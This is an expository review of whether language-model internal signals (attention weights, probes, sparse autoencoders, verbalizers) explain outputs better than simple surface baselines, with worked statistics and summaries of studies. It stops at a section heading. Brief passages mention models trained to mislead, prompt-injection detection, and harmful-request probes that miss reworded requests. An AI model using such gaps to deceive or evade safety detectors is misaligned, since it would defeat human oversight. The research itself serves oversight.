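# Internal signals of language models as explanations of their outputs, tested against simple baselines

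## What the signals are and what it means to beat a baseline

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a network repeatedly, adding one word or fragment each time. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every number it computes, but the numbers are not labeled, so even a complete record does not explain why the model gave one answer and not another.

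Interpretability researchers use internal signals as evidence about why a model produced an output. An internal signal is any quantity read from inside a model while it runs. Researchers most want such signals when a model's own account of itself might be wrong or dishonest. But the text can already contain the information a signal provides. Suppose a model answers a question about French cities with "Paris", and a tool reports that the concept "France" was active inside it. The report may well be true, but anyone who had read the question would have guessed it. To find out whether a signal adds something, researchers compare it with a simple baseline, which is a method that takes little effort and that the signal has to beat. A surface baseline is a simple baseline that uses only the visible text or the model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

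### From text to next-word scores

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its steps in a common notation. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token selects one row of a large table, and that row, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, becomes the token's first hidden state (also called its activation). The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two vectors to it and overwrites nothing:

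new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feedforward output

The attention step moves information between tokens. Every layer has several attention heads. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j up to and including i it computes a key vector kⱼ. It turns their dot products into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions m up to i, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies the hidden state at each of these positions by a learned matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the hidden state at position i. The feedforward step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

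After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A model's text can show that it got the grammar right without showing how. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a competent model gives a higher probability to "has" than to "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", although the nearest noun is plural. Attention must have carried information about the word "report" to the last position, because only attention moves information between positions.

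### Where each signal comes from

Attention weights are the numbers aᵢⱼ above, one for every head and pair of positions. Researchers often draw them as a heat map over the input. The weights give the proportions in which a head mixes earlier positions into the current one, but not the size of the vectors it mixes or what later layers do with the result.

Hidden states are vectors available at every layer and every token. Nobody can interpret them by eye, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from them, such as whether a statement is true. The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the model's own output matrix, as if that layer were the last, to rank possible next tokens.

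A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Another language model usually writes a short description of each feature after reading the texts that most activate the feature. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this practice. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and, without a feature dictionary, describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary sentences.

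Gradient attribution scores each part of the input by how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. It takes the derivative of an output score with respect to each token's starting vector, which requires access to the weights. A similar method deletes a token, runs the model again and records the change in probability. Its results look much like a gradient heat map, but it belongs with the surface methods because it needs only inputs and outputs.

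### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation of an output is a claim about what made the model produce it, such as a phrase in the prompt or an association learned in training. The claim is plausible if it convinces a reader, faithful if it reflects what caused the output, and useful if it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. People often confuse these properties, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. The judge might be better off with no explanation.

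An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, yet every highlight would misrepresent what influenced the model's output. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the opposite example of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful explanation but one from which no human can predict anything.

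Most people want explanations to be faithful, but nobody can observe faithfulness directly. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating it as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model itself loses something. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating it as an open problem, because researchers measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Usefulness is easier to measure, and it gives some evidence about faithfulness if the explanation is used to predict how the model responds to changed inputs. The punctuation trick indicates whether an answer is right, but it would help little in predicting what happens when someone replaces a particular word.

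### Predicting what the model would do

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the idea in 2017, and Hase and Bansal (2020) seem to have been the first to measure it for machine learning models, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two small neural classifiers. One classified movie reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output on the edited version. They then repeated the same items with an explanation of the original output. In another test,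 called forward simulation, students predicted outputs on new inputs before and after studying examples with explanations.

Two design choices made the result interpretable. The round without explanations gave each student a baseline, and Hase and Bansal balanced the items so that the classifier was right and wrong equally often and half the edits left its output unchanged. A student who always guessed the true label, or always guessed "no change", would therefore be right only half the time.

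Only two of the five explanation methods produced a clear gain anywhere. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on variations of an input, raised accuracy on the census records by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.83. A prototype method, which shows the stored example that an input most resembles, raised accuracy on counterfactual items by 9.53 points, plus or minus 8.55. Both intervals come close to zero, and about one of the twenty comparisons in the two results tables would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. LIME also uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its internal signals. The students' ratings of explanation quality did not predict whether the explanations helped them, although a modest link remains possible.

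Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models' written explanations of their own answers. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. Simulation precision is the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers, counting only the changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision ranged from about 77% to 84% on yes/no questions that need several reasoning steps, and from 85% to 93% on predicting which of two replies people would prefer. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, compared with 0.388 between human raters of plausibility).

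What Chen and colleagues did not run is the condition without an explanation. A precision of 80% is hard to interpret when nobody knows how well readers would have done from the question and answer alone. Later work restored the comparison, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes it compactly. A predictor P sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the changed input x′, with or without an explanation e:

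without: P(x, y, x′)  with: P(x, y, e, x′)

The uplift is the gain in accuracy from the left-hand version to the right-hand one. To test an internal signal, we replace e with the signal's output. Most observers today are language models, which are cheap enough to run on thousands of items.

Uplift belongs to a pairing of signal and observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger language model acting as judge. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger about 15, since it had less left to learn. For this reason Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

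normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proves that uplift is also limited, even for an ideal observer, by how much information the signal adds to the transcript.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An observer reads 100 transcripts, each with a proposed edit to the prompt, and predicts whether the edit would change the model's answer. The observer gets 75 right from the transcripts alone. The observer then repeats the task with the output of tool A, and separately with the output of tool B.

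| Outcome for each of the 100 items | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the tool | 67 | 71 |
| Right only with the tool | 8 | 10 |
| Right only without the tool | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong with and without the tool | 17 | 15 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 75% | 81% |

A developer could truthfully advertise tool A as 75% accurate, even though its uplift is zero. The tool changed 16 predictions, but it introduced errors as often as it corrected them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same pattern of offsetting gains and losses for three activation-reading tools on naturally occurring behaviours.

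Each item scores +1 if only the prediction with the tool was right, −1 if only the prediction without it was right, and 0 otherwise. The uplift is the average of these scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computes the standard error by dividing the variance of the scores by the number of items and taking the square root. For tool A the variance is 16/99, or 0.162, so the standard error is √(0.162/100), about 4.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −7.9 to +7.9 points, so the data are compatible both with a tool that doesn't help and with one that helps by five points.

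Tool B has an uplift of 6 points, or a normalised gain of 6/25 = 24%. Its standard error is 3.7 points and its interval runs from −1.3 to +13.3, so this too could be luck. McNemar's test, which compares only the 10 items gained with the 4 lost, leads to the same conclusion, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. With 400 items and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to roughly 2.4 to 9.6 and exclude zero.

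If the analyst had not paired the items and had compared the two accuracies, 75% and 81%, as if they came from separate sets of questions, the interval around tool B's 6 points would have been plus or minus 11.5 instead of 7.3. Intervals are also often too narrow, because researchers derive several edits from one prompt and treat them as independent, although related items carry less information. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

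Accuracy can also be misleading when the items are unbalanced. If 75 of the 100 edits leave the answer unchanged, a program that always outputs "unchanged" is 75% accurate without reading anything. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a predictor scores a random true case above a random false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.0. The program that always outputs "unchanged" gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

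### What a tie means, baseline by baseline

Tool A tied with an observer who had only the transcript. This comparison is the most relevant to whether a signal is worth having, and the tie shows that the signal added nothing this observer could use on these items. The signal may still have contained information that duplicated the text or that the observer failed to interpret.

The test items may also have left no room for a gain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Privileged information is information about a model that can be obtained from its internals but not from its inputs and outputs. If a verbalizer must name the currency of a country named in the prompt, any competent language model can answer correctly from the prompt and its own knowledge. Success on such a test is therefore no evidence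 of privileged information, and a tie with the baseline is only weak evidence against the verbalizer.

Word counts and lookup tables are cruder baselines. A word-count classifier learns which words go with which label, and a lookup table assigns each word a fixed meaning regardless of context. Neither does any reasoning, so a tie with one of them casts more doubt on a signal that supposedly captures an abstract concept such as deception or intent. At the least, a tie means the test gave no reason to think the signal had picked up more than vocabulary. Sometimes, though, the model itself relies on vocabulary. If it sorts customer emails by whether they contain "refund", a faithful signal will reflect that, and a word count will do just as well.

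Another baseline, stronger than its reputation suggests, is to ask the model why it answered as it did. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and found that the models' own explanations gave observers a normalised gain of 11 to 37%. Substituting explanations from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the gain came from what another capable model could have written. The small remainder is evidence that a model's explanations carry some information about its own workings. An internal signal can therefore perform no better than this baseline even when both carry such information.

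Researchers who leave out the baseline run into what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder, in which a tool gets credit for information that a plain question would have brought out. If the tool and the question do equally well, that result holds for models that explain themselves honestly but is little evidence about a model trained to mislead.

A plain classifier, or probe, trained on raw hidden states is another kind of baseline. It also uses internals, so it tests whether a more complex method improves on a simple one. If SAE features detect a property no better than a probe trained on the same hidden states, the SAE has added nothing to detection, though the hidden states may be highly informative. The SAE might still be useful for other purposes, because a probe needs labelled examples of a property someone has already thought of. A successful probe also doesn't establish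 that the model itself uses the information the probe extracts.

Finally, researchers can apply the whole method to a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. On the probing tasks in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, probes reached 94% accuracy on the hidden states of a trained model and 84% on those of a randomly initialised one. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still recover a good deal about which words were there. Training therefore accounts for ten points of the trained model's accuracy, even though that accuracy is 44 points above the chance level of 50%.

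In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings, SAE features from random models got describability scores close to those of features from trained models. When the scores are this close, a high score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The trained model's features may still differ in ways the score doesn't measure, and Heap and colleagues found signs that they do. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

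## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are the easiest internal signal to read, because a program can display them directly as shading over the text. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights explain the output.

### From weights to heat maps

An attention head gets its weights by comparing queries with keys. The vectors that the weights then mix are called value vectors, written vⱼ:

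aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)  outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The example below uses invented numbers for an attention head at the last token of the three-token review "Dreadful acting throughout". The key vectors have d = 4 entries, so √d = 2.

| Token | q·k | Divided by √d | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Length of weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadful | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.33 |
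| acting | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | 0.49 |
| throughout | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 0) | 0.09 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights, and the output is about (0.29, 0.76). A heat map of this head would show "Dreadful" darkest. If the model rated the review as negative, the weight alone wouldn't establish that this word was the cause. Most people would still conclude that it was, because a person would have given the same reason and because the weight is a real part of the computation.

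### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no earlier formal test of that claim when they wrote *Attention is not Explanation*. They tested small classifiers and question-answering systems. In these models, an encoder turned each word into a hidden state, one attention layer averaged the hidden states, and a final layer produced the answer. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so each word's hidden state can carry information from the whole text.

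They reasoned that if attention explains the output, the weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention's average correlation with gradient attribution ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. Its average correlation with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is deleted, ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores was higher, by more than 0.2 on average. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

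Jain and Wallace also expected that very different weights would give a different output, so they held the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative movie review, the trained weights were highest on "waste". Another set of weights, highest on "was", gave the same score of 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. They then used an optimizer to find the weights that differed most from the trained ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the largest possible. One exception was a classifier that detected diabetes from hospital records. When it had detected the disease, probably from a few telling words, changing the weights did change the output.

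In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested removing weights from classifiers with five or ten classes. They set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But for 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the class predicted by their main recurrent model. This may be partly because a document about sports tends to mention sports in several sentences.

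They then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed, reasoning that a good importance ranking should change it after few removals. Removing items in order of attention often took fewer removals than removing them at random, but usually more than ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

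In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but disputed their experiment with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found it unsurprising that alternatives existed, because the classifier reduces a whole text, on average 179 tokens for the reviews in one dataset, to a single number that many different weightings could produce. They regarded attention as *an* explanation, which could be true even if there were others.

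Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was a uniform baseline, the same model trained with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, an accuracy measure for which 1 is perfect, by less than 0.01 (from 0.964 to 0.960, and from 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both datasets from the argument, since a model that doesn't need attention provides little evidence about whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

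In the next test, they imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word separately. Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete second model, to match the first model's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
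|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, and helped more than weights the network learned for itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that they identify the words the LSTM itself relied on, because a list of typical sentiment words might help the simple network too.

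The adversary's results partly supported Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter found complete models that classified as accurately as the originals with very different attention weights. The difference averaged between 0.41 and 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. The adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on three of the four datasets, but their existence means that the same outputs can come with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction should therefore be cautious.

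The claims that survived on both sides are fairly modest. In recurrent classifiers, attention beats a random ranking but often loses to gradients, and a heat map doesn't uniquely determine the output, though the weights aren't arbitrary. None of the three papers measured uplift, which is whether a person with the heat map would predict the model's behaviour better than a person with only the text.

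The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later study that attributed the disagreement to the type of task. The study found that attention agreed with other importance measures when a model compared two texts, but not when it classified a single text. Jain and Wallace's results only partly fit this finding. Their sentence-pair task had some of the higher correlations between attention and leave-one-out scores, at about 0.44, but question answering on news articles, which also involves two texts, had one of the lowest, at 0.16.

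*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers worried about attention's faithfulness when saliency methods were already available. Saliency methods, which include gradient attribution and deletion scores, relate the input directly to the output, which is what someone looking at a heat map wants to know, whereas an attention weight describes one step in between. I think saliency methods are the better default, though Ferrando and colleagues note that popular ones disagree with each other and can be insensitive to changes in the model. Jain and Wallace declined to treat gradients as ground truth for similar reasons.

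### Why a large weight can mislead

An attention weight applies to the hidden state at a position, not to the word itself. After a recurrent encoder, the hidden state at "was" may contain much of the information from "waste", so moving attention between them may have little effect on the model's output. This would explain why attention did well in the models whose encoders treat words separately. Serrano and Smith also found that far fewer attention weights had to be removed to change a decision when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words. Transformers mix tokens again at every layer, so by the middle of the network the hidden state at one position can contain information from most of the preceding text.

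Value vectors also vary in length. In the three-token example, "Dreadful" has almost three times the weight of "acting" but contributes less to the output, because its value vector is a quarter as long. Ferrando and colleagues describe corrections that multiply each weight by the length of its transformed value vector, and others that combine weights across layers. These methods compared well with gradients and deletion on a set of classification benchmarks, although critics consider the usual way of combining layers too simple.

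On long inputs, different sets of attention weights can also give a head exactly the same output. Suppose a head has value vectors of 128 numbers and the prompt has 1,000 tokens. Keeping the output fixed imposes 128 conditions on the 1,000 weights, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 imposes one more. That leaves at least 871 independent directions in which the weights could shift without changing the output. *Order in the Court* cites a correction for this by Brunner and colleagues.

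The weights also have to add up to 1 even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Language models commonly put the surplus weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. "Dreadful" is the first word of its review, so we couldn't tell from the weight alone whether the head was responding to the word or to its position.

### Tests on large language models

The models of 2019 had one or two attention layers, while a current model may have a thousand heads or more, so a heat map has to show either selected heads or an average. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, averaged attention weights over every head and layer in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On each of four classification tasks, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with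 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is chance.

Attention's win rates ranged from 44% to 95%. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and attention exceeded that level in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Attention also beat gradient attribution in 25 of the 28, the reverse of the usual result in 2019. The gradient scores often ranked function words such as "a" highest.

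These rates depend heavily on how the test is done. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected tokens with words from other texts instead of deleting them, Llama 3.2's win rate on judging whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%, while Qwen 2.5's stayed at about 77%. Changing the prompt lowered GPT-2's win rate on movie-review sentences from 72.7% to 43.4%, although GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the sentences correctly with those prompts, so there may not have been much of a decision to explain. In three models, they also found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words that people had marked as important.

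*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) evaluates raw attention from the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The test blanks out tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on each token's score. An existing version made a random baseline look better than attention on movie reviews (0.132 against 0.052) because the random scores were higher on average, so about 80 tokens survived, compared with 17 for attention. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of tokens.

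With that correction, attention beat random scores at identifying tokens that preserve the output, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 on one model and 0.461 against 0.365 on the other. It roughly tied with random scores at identifying tokens whose removal changes the output, averaging 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499. Plain gradients did about as well as attention on the first measure. They did clearly better than attention on the second measure for one model and slightly worse for the other. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention, value vectors and gradients, had the best average on the second measure. Serrano and Smith had likewise found that multiplying attention by its gradient often worked a little better than the gradient alone. The methods in Huang and Chan's test beat random scores only when more than half the tokens remained, so even in this test the top few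 tokens were a poor summary.

Attention can also be used to choose which parts of a transcript to examine closely. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests thirteen signals for choosing which tokens to pass to a verbalizer when searching for prompt injections or concealed information. Four of the signals came from attention, including one that measured how little weight fell on the opening tokens. A plain classifier that used only a token's position and its place in the chat format outperformed the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples, whereas the labels were used only to choose among the signals and set their direction. A later section covers an automated search for useful signals in models with planted decision rules.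 That search also tried attention features and dropped them, while gradient attribution helped.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

When a language model answers from several documents, a user may want to know which passage the answer came from. The obvious attention-based method, which *AttnTrace* (2025) uses as a baseline, is to average the attention weights from the answer's tokens to each passage's tokens. Averaging keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they have more tokens, but it also dilutes the weight on a single decisive sentence in a long passage.

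In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) begin by observing that attention heads differ. In one of their examples, a model answers that a football player's shortest field goal was 21 yards and lists all three field-goal distances. One head puts high weights on exactly those numbers in the source text, while two others put high weights on apparently unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, the weight is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

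Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score of a source s, which can be a sentence or a single token, is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the total weight that head h in layer l gives to the source, averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the sources and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, then fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked the probability.

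AT2 was tested on summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on tracing a reasoning model's answers back to its written thoughts. The tests measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a separate model fitted to many removals for each new answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

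This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which sources influence an answer, and that averaging hides much of it. But attention isn't the only way to get this information. AT2 learns to predict the effect of removing sources, and anyone who can delete text and read the answer's probability can measure that effect without any internal signal. The advantage of attention here is speed. For similar quality, the fitted alternative needs at least 32 runs of the model per answer, while AT2, once trained, takes less than half the time of a single run. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved answers on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each draw on two passages mixed with distractors. The improvement was larger than with averaged attention or 32 removals.

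The gap in compute may narrow. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) estimates the effect of deleting each token without deleting them one at a time. Computing the exact effects for a prompt of n tokens takes n evaluations of the model. If the model's output responds smoothly enough to partial deletions, the paper's method estimates every effect to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of evaluations that grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the prompt is. Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run, and the paper tests the method only on a small retrieval task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Single deletions can also miss relevant passages, because if two passages contain the same fact, deleting either one may not change the output. AT2 deletes random halves of the context, so it sometimes removes both passages.

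Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not compare AT2 with a surface baseline such as word overlap or similarity of meaning between the answer and each source. In the football example, searching the text for "21" would have found the right sentence. Similarity would be a reasonable alternative to AT2 if the user wants a citation, meaning a passage that supports the answer whether or not the model used it. It could fail as an explanation when the model had learned the answer in training and would have given it without the passage. Removing the passage would show this, and a method trained to predict the effect of removal should too. A test of whether AT2 improves on surface baselines would need such cases, where the passage that best matches the answer is not the one that influenced it.

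## Hidden states read by probing classifiers

Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, have predicted with high accuracy whether a request is harmful or an answer will be wrong. How much this accuracy explains about the model's output depends on where it comes from.

### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will answer trivia questions correctly. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions and saves the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but hasn't started to answer. The model then answers, and the researcher labels each question 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The probe is usually a logistic regression:

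p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one learned weight for each of its entries, and b is a learned constant. With an invented hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1), and with w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the predicted probability of a right answer is 0.82. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

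which is the form used in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The first term is large when the probe gives the true labels low probability. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples can fit the labels by chance.

The researcher then tests the probe on questions it wasn't trained on. For instance, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compresses the hidden states from 2,048 entries to 16 before fitting the regression. In each of five rounds, it fits both the compression and the probe on four fifths of the questions and tests the probe on the rest.

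*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler probe that needs no optimisation. The probe's direction is the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for those it answered incorrectly. The probe scores a new question by how far the question's hidden state lies along this direction. It performed as well with 2,560 labelled questions as with 48,540.

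### Accuracy that comes from the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests this on ELMo, a recurrent language model, using probes that predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word should have. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

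| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. It could therefore have memorised most of the real tags word by word, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech.

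Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states, because memorising is easier when word identity is easy to extract from them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. Low selectivity alone therefore doesn't prove that a probe learned the task itself. Another check is to train the same probe on a randomly initialised model, as in SAEBench.

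Newer controls test for the shortcut a probe seems likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

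### Harmful requests and word counts

A control task doesn't show whether the words alone could predict the real label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate when trained and tested on the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless. But Naive Bayes, a decades-old method, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, using only counts of words and short phrases.

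The probes did much worse on new datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B was trained to separate the harmful questions in BeaverTailsEval from everyday instructions. It did so with 99.5% accuracy, but detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model detected none of the requests in HarmBench. Most probes still classified the large majority of new harmless prompts correctly, so their main error was to classify unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless.

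Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the test requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on AdvBench correctly classified only 20.6% of these cleaned requests as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful datasets. The 20.6% result supports this conclusion better than the 96.0% result does, because a probe that treats most unfamiliar text as harmless would also classify the rephrased requests correctly.

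Three of the models could still identify harmful requests when Wang and colleagues asked them directly, classifying between 96.5% and 100% of requests correctly. The harmful and harmless training examples came from different datasets with different styles, so nothing in the training data favoured a probe that detected harmfulness over one that detected style. The Naive Bayes comparison used familiar datasets, so it doesn't show which method would work better on new ones.

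### Predicting wrong answers

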